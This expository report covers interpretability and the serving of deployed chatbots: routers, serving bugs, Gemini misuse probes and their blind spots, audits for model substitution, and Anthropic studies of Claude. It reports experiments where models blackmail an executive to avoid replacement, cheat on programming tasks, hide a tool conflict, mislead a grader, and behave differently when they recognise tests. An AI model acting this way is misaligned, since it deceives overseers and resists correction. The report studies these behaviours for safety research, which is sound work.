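| Numerical precision | Weights if the provider rounds them, otherwise small changes in activations | Probe thresholds, close calls between two tokens |
| Sampling settings | Output, then later activations | Predictions of what the model will write |
| Safety filters | Output | Explanations of refusals |
| Updates under the same name | Weights or any other part | Potentially all of them |

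### What the network reads

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. None of the changes affected the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. A Claude Code user and an API customer could therefore have used the same version of Claude Opus and got noticeably different results.

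One change added a line to the system prompt, the instructions a company places before the user's text. The line limited final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm, but when a broader set of tests was run later, scores on one of them fell by 3%. Anthropic removed the line after four days.

Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer back to why it made each edit. To save computation, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium for about a month, which made the model think less before it answered.

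All three changes altered the network's input text but not its weights. Circuits can fail after much smaller changes, as Rai and colleagues found when they replaced names with "Person X". Earlier messages can also change the meaning of a later one. OpenAI notes that a request that seems ordinary by itself may read differently after signs of distress, and it trains ChatGPT to take those signs into account. An experiment on single messages would miss whatever mechanism uses those signs. Memory features raise the same problem because they add notes from earlier chats to the prompt.

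Tools also add text. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists ten tools for that model, including web search, a code interpreter and computer use. If a chatbot runs code to do a sum, a finding about the network's arithmetic circuit no longer explains the answer. The same model can have different tools in different products. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released healthcare configurations of several existing models in November 2026. These configurations search a dedicated index of medical sources.

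Even the step that converts a user's input into numbers can have bugs. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The company advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

### Which network answers

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could switch models in the middle of a ChatGPT conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the router works message by message and that each switch is temporary. At first the router sent such messages to reasoning models, but by October OpenAI (2025) was planning to send many of them to GPT-5 Instant instead.

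One conversation can therefore contain replies from two models. This especially complicates safety research, because the messages most important to it, such as those from someone in acute distress, are the most likely to go to another model.

Requests can also be sent to the wrong servers by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a million-token context window. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor replies repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic did not say whether the servers held different weights.

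Providers also update the model behind a name. OpenAI's API offers "chat-latest", which points to the newest model that paying ChatGPT users have. OpenAI updated it on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, so a researcher who tested it in September and December would have tested different snapshots. The model behind a name with a version number can change too. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without renaming it.

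Updates to a deployed chatbot can be large. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025 to improve its replies to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. An analysis of how the model replied to people in distress in September could have been badly out of date a month later.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID never change, but some aliases look like IDs. "claude-sonnet-4-6" is an ID for one fixed snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. Even when the weights are fixed, the router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change. Anthropic tells customers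 that such a change is the most likely cause if the model behind an ID starts behaving differently.

Providers also retire old versions. OpenAI announced that it would shut down the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 on August 10, 2026. Once a provider withdraws a closed model, outsiders can no longer repeat even the simplest tests on it.

A provider may also quantize a model's weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit weight. Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly, which may or may not affect a given finding. It rarely did much harm to the probes in Duan's study, but that result doesn't cover circuits.

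Copies with identical weights can also give different answers, because different chips and software add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 questions. They always took the most probable token, which should remove all randomness, yet the texts never matched exactly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may then differ.

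### Between the last layer and the screen

Sampling software chooses each token on the basis of the network's logits. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly it favours the highest ones:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 3 logits, as in the clean run of the patching example. At a temperature of 1, "Paris" is 20 times as likely as "Rome". At 0.5 it is about 400 times as likely, and at 2 only 4.5 times. The internal computation is the same in all three cases, but users would see the wrong answer at very different rates. Researchers can set the temperature on their own copy of a model but not on GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI allows no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities.

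Software often also discards unlikely tokens before choosing one. Two more of the faults Anthropic reported in 2025 occurred in this final stage. In one, a misconfiguration gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The other fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computed token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but on Google's TPU chips some later steps used 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped. Anthropic had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a fast method for finding the top tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on details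 such as how many requests the chip was processing together, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, the model studied in the Dallas experiment. While the bug was active, the network could have gone from Dallas to Texas to "Austin", as Lindsey and colleagues described, and the software could still have discarded "Austin".

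Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed random. Anthropic needed weeks to find the cause, so a user has little chance of telling a serving fault from a change in the model.

Safety filters can replace or stop a reply without changing how the network computed it. For example, OpenAI runs a monitor for GPT-6 Astra that checks some agent work in the background and can halt a conversation for review. A chatbot's refusal may come from the network or from a filter, and a steering vector for refusal helps explain only the refusals that the network generates.

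### Probes for Gemini

Some filters are interpretability tools. A probe can check every request with little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations that the probe uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because people who defend computer systems ask many similar questions.

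They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on kinds of text that differed from the training data:

- ordinary requests from a different Google product than the one that supplied the training examples;
- harmless questions about security, both single messages and longer conversations;
- conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns;
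- prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, some with an attack request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code;
- attacks altered with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training;
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

Long prompts broke the standard designs. A linear probe gives each token a score, $w \cdot x_j$, and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens:

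$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token in an attack scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average score is above 0. A 100-token attack alone averages 4. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens that includes the attack, the average is −0.999, almost the same as with no attack.

Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this but makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt would trigger one about 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and about 59% of the time at 900,000.

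The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt and computes a weighted average in each position, then takes the highest of these averages:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar v_t$$

Here $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight that sets how much the token counts. A single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum, and a short attack no longer disappears in a long prompt. The study also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and, on its own, found one that relies on maximum scores.

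| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
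| Highest single token (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Sliding windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The probes in the top two rows both learn a direction in the same way, from short prompts, but combine the token scores differently. That change alone cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to under 2%. So the activations still contained a recognisable sign of the attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, but averaging the scores had hidden it. The finding that the model represents attack requests in a form a probe can detect carried over to long prompts, although the original probe did not work on them.

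Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much. The other shifts had no comparable fix. The selected probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the disguised ones. The moving-average probe did far better on both but raised false alarms on 75% of the harmless security conversations.

Kramár and colleagues ranked the methods by a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%. They write at one point that a variant of their probe outperforms all the language models, but its score in the main results is 2.50%, which is still worse than Flash's. The stronger argument for the probe is its cost, which was over 10,000 times lower.

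Combining the probe with the language model worked better than using either alone. In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than sending all of them, although most of the differences between these settings were within the margin of error.

Google has since put probes informed by this research into versions of Gemini that people use. The error rates above come from test data, not live traffic. The study covers one kind of misuse and examines only users' messages, not the model's replies. The researchers acknowledge that they have largely not solved the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence.

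### When the target is rare

Low error rates on a test set can still mean that nearly all alarms in a product are false. Suppose that a probe catches 95% of harmful conversations and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations break down like this:

| | Conversations | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
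| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Only about 0.9% of the probe's alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, 99% of its alarms would be correct. The difference comes entirely from the share of conversations that are harmful, since the probe's error rates are the same in both cases.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct. On short prompts, the Gemini probe caught 91.4% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary requests, which is still far above that rate. If one request in 10,000 were an attack (an assumption, since Google has not published the real share), about 1.3% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

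This is why Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms so heavily, and why a cascade is appealing. If a second check confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, it would keep about 86 true and 100 false alarms out of the 10,094, so 46% of those it kept would be right. This assumes that the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the same innocent questions about security confuse both checks, the improvement will be smaller.

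A probe with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm only triggers a closer look. Its alarms would be a poor basis for closing accounts or for estimating how often users attempt attacks. Someone who counted alarms in the example would conclude that 1% of conversations are harmful, about a hundred times the true share.

### Which model does an interface serve?

Applying a finding to a chatbot requires knowing which model is answering. The usual evidence is the company's label, but resellers in particular have a reason to serve a cheaper model than the one advertised. Cai and colleagues tested ways for outsiders to check, mainly by trying to distinguish open models from their 8-bit quantized versions.

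| Check | Result | How a provider could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what it is | It names its family and developer, but gets its size or precision right less than 5% of the time | Give it another name in the system prompt |
| Train a classifier on its writing | 49% to 52% correct, no better than guessing | No effort needed |
| Compare the distribution of its answers with a trusted copy's | With 20% of answers from the 8-bit version, detection fell to the false-alarm rate | Substitute only some of the time |
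| Run benchmarks | Scores mostly too close to separate, such as 78.2% and 77.8% for Llama 3 70B on one test | Recognise the questions and send them to the real model |
| Compare the probabilities of tokens | The strongest signal, though chips and software also cause differences | Stop providing the probabilities |

Bigger substitutions are easier to detect. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar classifiers identified the right model about 98% of the time when distinguishing different models and about 80% when distinguishing sizes within one family. Quantized versions are harder to detect, as are providers who mix models.

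*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduced a method called IRIS that uses only the returned text and does better on both problems. An auditor repeatedly asks the model for something random, such as a string of 16 random bits. Language models are bad at producing random output, and their biases differ from model to model. The auditor first collects strings from a trusted copy of the model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on statistics such as how often each symbol follows another. A response that would be unusual for the trusted model counts as a "tell".

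Suppose that a provider sends a share $\epsilon$ of requests to a substitute, and a share $q$ of the substitute's responses are tells. The chance that $m$ requests produce no tell from the substitute is $(1-\epsilon q)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon q m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, the auditor needs

$$m^* = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

requests. Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with a 4-bit version secretly replacing the 16-bit one. With random bits, 42% of the 4-bit model's responses were tells. If the provider substitutes it for 10% of requests and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, then

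$$m^* = \frac{\ln 20}{0.1 \times 0.42} = \frac{3.00}{0.042} \approx 72$$

When the prompt asked for a number from a range of 100 instead of random bits, only 6% of responses were tells, and none were once the classifier could no longer use the length and format of the answer. Larger models were easier to audit with random bits. At 4 billion parameters, every 4-bit response was a tell, which reduces the number of requests needed to about 30.

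However, although 72 requests are enough to see a tell, they are not enough to prove substitution, because honest services also produce tells. In a control that compared two runs of the 16-bit model, the rate of tells was up to 3%. At 3%, an honest service would produce at least one tell in 72 requests 89% of the time. On average, the honest service would produce about 2 tells and the cheating one about 5, which are hard to distinguish. Keeping the rates of false accusations and missed substitutions both near 5% would take about 300 to 400 requests, by a standard approximation.

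Zhang and colleagues note that, in general, a stricter definition of a tell makes false accusations rarer, but confirming how rare they are requires thousands of responses from the trusted copy. They calculate that 3,000 such responses are enough to audit at most 50 requests.

Their larger test therefore compares the number of tells with the rate in honest cases. They used 17 commercial and open models, mixed the responses themselves, and allowed 80 requests per audit. When 30% of responses came from another model, the audit detected it 85% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest cases. When 10% came from another model, it detected only 30% of cases. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs because the method could not separate them well enough, including some close relatives such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini.

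IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of real providers that were supposedly serving the same open model. These flags don't prove cheating, because the providers differed in software as well as in declared precision, and the test can't separate the two. A difference in random strings also doesn't show that a circuit or feature has changed. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the audit. A simple text classifier recognised three of four reworded requests for random bits, and a provider could send only the requests it recognised to the real model.

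Both studies assume that the auditor has a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can run a trusted copy of an open model. For Claude or GPT-6, the closest substitute is the developer's own API, so these tests can expose a dishonest reseller but can't establish that the API runs the checkpoint from the developer's research paper. A chatbot's website is even harder to compare, because its hidden system prompt can also change the random strings.

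Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a chip that can certify which software and weights they are running. In their test on a Llama model, using one reduced throughput by about 3% under heavy load and increased the time to the first token by 16%. If a developer published a fingerprint of the weights that its researchers had studied, users could check that a service runs those weights. This check works only if the provider agrees to take part, and it would cover only the components that run inside the protected environment.

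## What do developers' studies of their own released models show?

When a model is closed, only its developer can run experiments on the weights that customers use. Anthropic has published three long studies of this kind besides its work on the Jacobian lens. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations of emotions (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained models to describe activations in words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026), and Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it.

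Each study is about a product that people could use, but some of the most striking experiments ran on checkpoints that Anthropic never released.

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Sofroniew and colleagues | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |
| Inputs | Mostly short prompts that the researchers chose | Stories by the model, pairs of activities, test scenarios | Ordinary text, tests, and some real conversations |
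| Method | Tracing in a stand-in model, then interventions in the original | Averaging activations into vectors, then steering | Descriptions of activations, then checks by other methods |
| Checkpoint | The production model | An earlier snapshot for blackmail, apparently the final one elsewhere | Opus 4.6, early checkpoints of it, and a deliberately misaligned Haiku |

### Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and it was still the company's lightweight production model when the study came out, so the model studied had the same weights as a product in use. However, most of the prompts did not resemble what users type, and the researchers did much of the tracing in a second model built to approximate it.

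The stand-in replaces only the model's MLPs. For each prompt, the researchers correct for the stand-in's errors and copy the attention patterns from the original. They calculate how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others and delete the weak links. The result, an attribution graph, is a hypothesis about the original model. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, also demonstrates it on simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

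Nobody can interpret the corrections, and because the attention patterns are copied, the graph cannot show how the model formed them. When Claude completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small", one important step changed the attention patterns, so the graph could not show it. Lindsey and colleagues present this case as something like a counterexample to their method.

Lindsey and colleagues ran the follow-up interventions on the original model, but some are more informative than others. The procedure holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so any effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. They also fixed their labels for groups of features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust their interpretation afterwards.

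The best-known case is a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers replaced the features for the planned rhyme, "rabbit", with one for "green", which changed the couplet's final word only when they did it at the line break before the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. This figure measures how often an inserted plan determines the line's last word, not how often Claude plans its own rhymes. The researchers found words that Claude had planned on its own in only about half of the poems they examined.

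The arithmetic example is a rare test of whether a mechanism found with a bare prompt also operates in a conversation. To complete "calc: 36+59=", Claude used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. When a user asked the same question in chat format, the researchers found the same features active. The user then asked how Claude had got the answer, and it incorrectly said that it had carried the 1, as taught in school.

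The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. This is better evidence that the feature is general than another sum would have been, although the researchers found texts like this one by looking for places where the feature was active.

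A feature that is active in several languages may not be equally influential in each. Lindsey and colleagues compared the "opposite of small" prompt in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for roughly one prompt in four, and all these examples come from that group. The study provides little evidence about how Claude handled the rest.

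### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues started from 171 words for emotions. For each one, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations, skipping the first 49 tokens of each story. With $\bar h_e$ for the average over stories about emotion $e$, the emotion's vector is

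$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

They then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most, to strip out influences that have nothing to do with emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, raising only the dose made "afraid" more active and "calm" less so. The vectors also affect the model's choices. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities, ranked 64 activities by Elo score, and then steered the model while it read some of them. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain turns an even choice into one that the activity wins about 77% of the time. The steering was strong, since the added vector was half as long as a typical activation.

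In one experiment on blackmail, the model plays an email assistant that learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the test too readily "to ever blackmail in this scenario". Anthropic's public summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, also discloses that the snapshot was unreleased, but says that the released model "rarely" behaves this way, rather than never.

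The two documents also differ on what the main figure, 22%, measures. In the paper, it is how often the snapshot blackmailed the executive in one particular scenario, while in the summary it is the rate across a set of similar scenarios. In either case, it is not the rate for the released version of Claude.

The paper mentions the substitution only for blackmail, which implies that the other experiments used the final snapshot. One of those tests cheating on programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, such as writing a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The table shows the effect of adding or subtracting a vector 5% as long as a typical activation.

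| | No steering | Towards "desperate" | Away from "calm" | Towards "calm", or away from "desperate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario (earlier snapshot) | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Cheating on the list task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70% in a test across seven programming tasks and a wider range of steering strengths. In one example, the steered model's writing was calm and methodical as it cheated, so a reader of the transcript would have seen no sign of the steering.

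This is good evidence that the vectors can control the behaviour. It is less certain that they explain the behaviour when the model isn't steered. The "desperate" vector was more active on versions of the scenario that produced more blackmail, but there were only six versions. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so a drop doesn't show that the opposite emotion was the cause. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a point, but stronger steering reduced it, apparently because the model stopped planning and told the whole company about the affair. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other representations are probably involved.

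Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the final model with its base model, using the same vectors for both. Activity on the vectors was similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models. They find this assumption consistent with their other results, but they did not measure whether the directions had changed during post-training.

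The researchers call these patterns "functional emotions" and state that the patterns do not imply any subjective experience. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, including that of a user or a character in a story, and don't track one character's mood over time.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same basic shape as a sparse autoencoder, but its middle layer is text. It consists of two models that both start out as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

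$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

AR is the reconstructor and $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructor's squared error is 3 (invented numbers), the score is 0.7.

Both models are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use, while the reconstructor learns to use them better. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

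The score doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The bigger problem is that the descriptions often include details that aren't in the text, such as a quotation about a white jacket in the notes on the carrot poem. The reconstructions improved throughout training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same, so a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a given sentence is true.

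Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to check claims one by one. These results cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. A claim such as "the model suspects a trick" can't be checked that way, and the verbaliser is a capable language model that could write a plausible thought that the model being studied never had.

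### What the audit of Opus 4.6 found

For this reason the researchers used the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they then tested in other ways.

Early checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. This suggested a problem in the training data, and the researchers found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers. This is one of the most convincing results in the study because the data existed independently of the method. It explains a fault in early checkpoints, so it is no reason to expect the same fault in the released model.

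In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" active while the model read the question. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers conclude that the model registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports the claim about early calculation much more directly than the claim about intent.

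In a third check, the researchers edited the description. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit did not specify which number to give, so the description seems to have captured something that affected the choice. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was already fragile.

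The same technique extended the finding about rhymes to a newer Claude model, Opus 4.6. On the carrot couplet, the technique's descriptions mentioned "rabbit" at the line break. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" altered the rhyme in about half of the attempts. Two Claude models, studied with different methods, therefore both show signs of planning, but this evidence comes from a single couplet.

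#### Does Claude recognise tests without saying so?

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test shows little about how the model treats users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader check the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being tested. One sign was enough to flag the whole transcript.

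On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public summary, gives rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. Those conversations came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, and these users may differ from others. The result is still unusual because few interpretability results involve real conversations.

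The summary puts the first figure as Claude being "aware" of the evaluation on 26% of problems. That is stronger than the paper allows. If each description has an independent chance $p$ of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in 50 is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

If $p$ is 0.6%, this comes to 26%, so the figure could arise if the grader flagged about one description in 170. It would also change if the researchers sampled 20 tokens or 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

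The measure is fairly reliable for comparisons. Steering the model towards recognising tests raised it in all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven cases. However, in the blackmail test the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a remark showed no trace of it. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that the model took a situation to be real.

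#### An audit with a known answer

To test whether NLAs help an investigator, the researchers used a model whose hidden motive they already knew, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from an earlier Anthropic auditing exercise. This version had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned from documents about a made-up research paper that reward models give such recipes higher scores. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind such habits.

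Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. When the agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the made-up paper, search alone worked well and the NLA did not help.

Two choices probably favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer produced explanations that mentioned individual habits but not the motive, and someone auditing a new model would not know which layer to use. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then made no further changes to the rules. The extension is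 defensible, but the researchers were testing their own method when they made it.

An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so using it to monitor all of a deployed chatbot's traffic is impractical. Google's Gemini probes need far less compute but detect only what their designers trained them to detect.

### What system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. Several of the findings above first appeared in system cards or came from the audits they describe. A newer model's card can also include evidence relevant to interpretability that was gathered without examining the model's internals.

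| Model | Finding | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Suppressing its recognition of tests increased misaligned behaviour | Activations |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It computed an answer before calling a tool, then reported its own answer | Activations |
| Claude Mythos Preview | It used a forbidden macro and labelled the script as macro-free, apparently to mislead a grader | Activations |
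| Claude Mythos 5.2 | It solves problems without writing out its reasoning much better than earlier Claude models | Behaviour |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Its written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's | Written reasoning |

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the last two findings, both from the newest models. The first is in Anthropic's joint card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the second is in a report by OpenAI. Both concern how much a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning, and neither identifies a mechanism. The research on probes for Gemini gives error rates for a misuse detector. Because these findings answer different questions, it would be wrong to use them to rank the three companies' models by transparency.

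These studies explain why developers have become more interested in activations. If a model can work through a problem without writing anything down, someone who reads only its output will miss part of what it does. In the Mythos Preview case, for example, the model's written output contained none of the reasoning about a grader that the NLA descriptions suggested. The model was still in training at the time, and the evidence that it meant to mislead anyone comes from those descriptions. Anthropic's summary nevertheless says the descriptions "revealed" Claude thinking about how to avoid detection.

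### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. It had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and to trace unwanted behaviour to its cause. It is also continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

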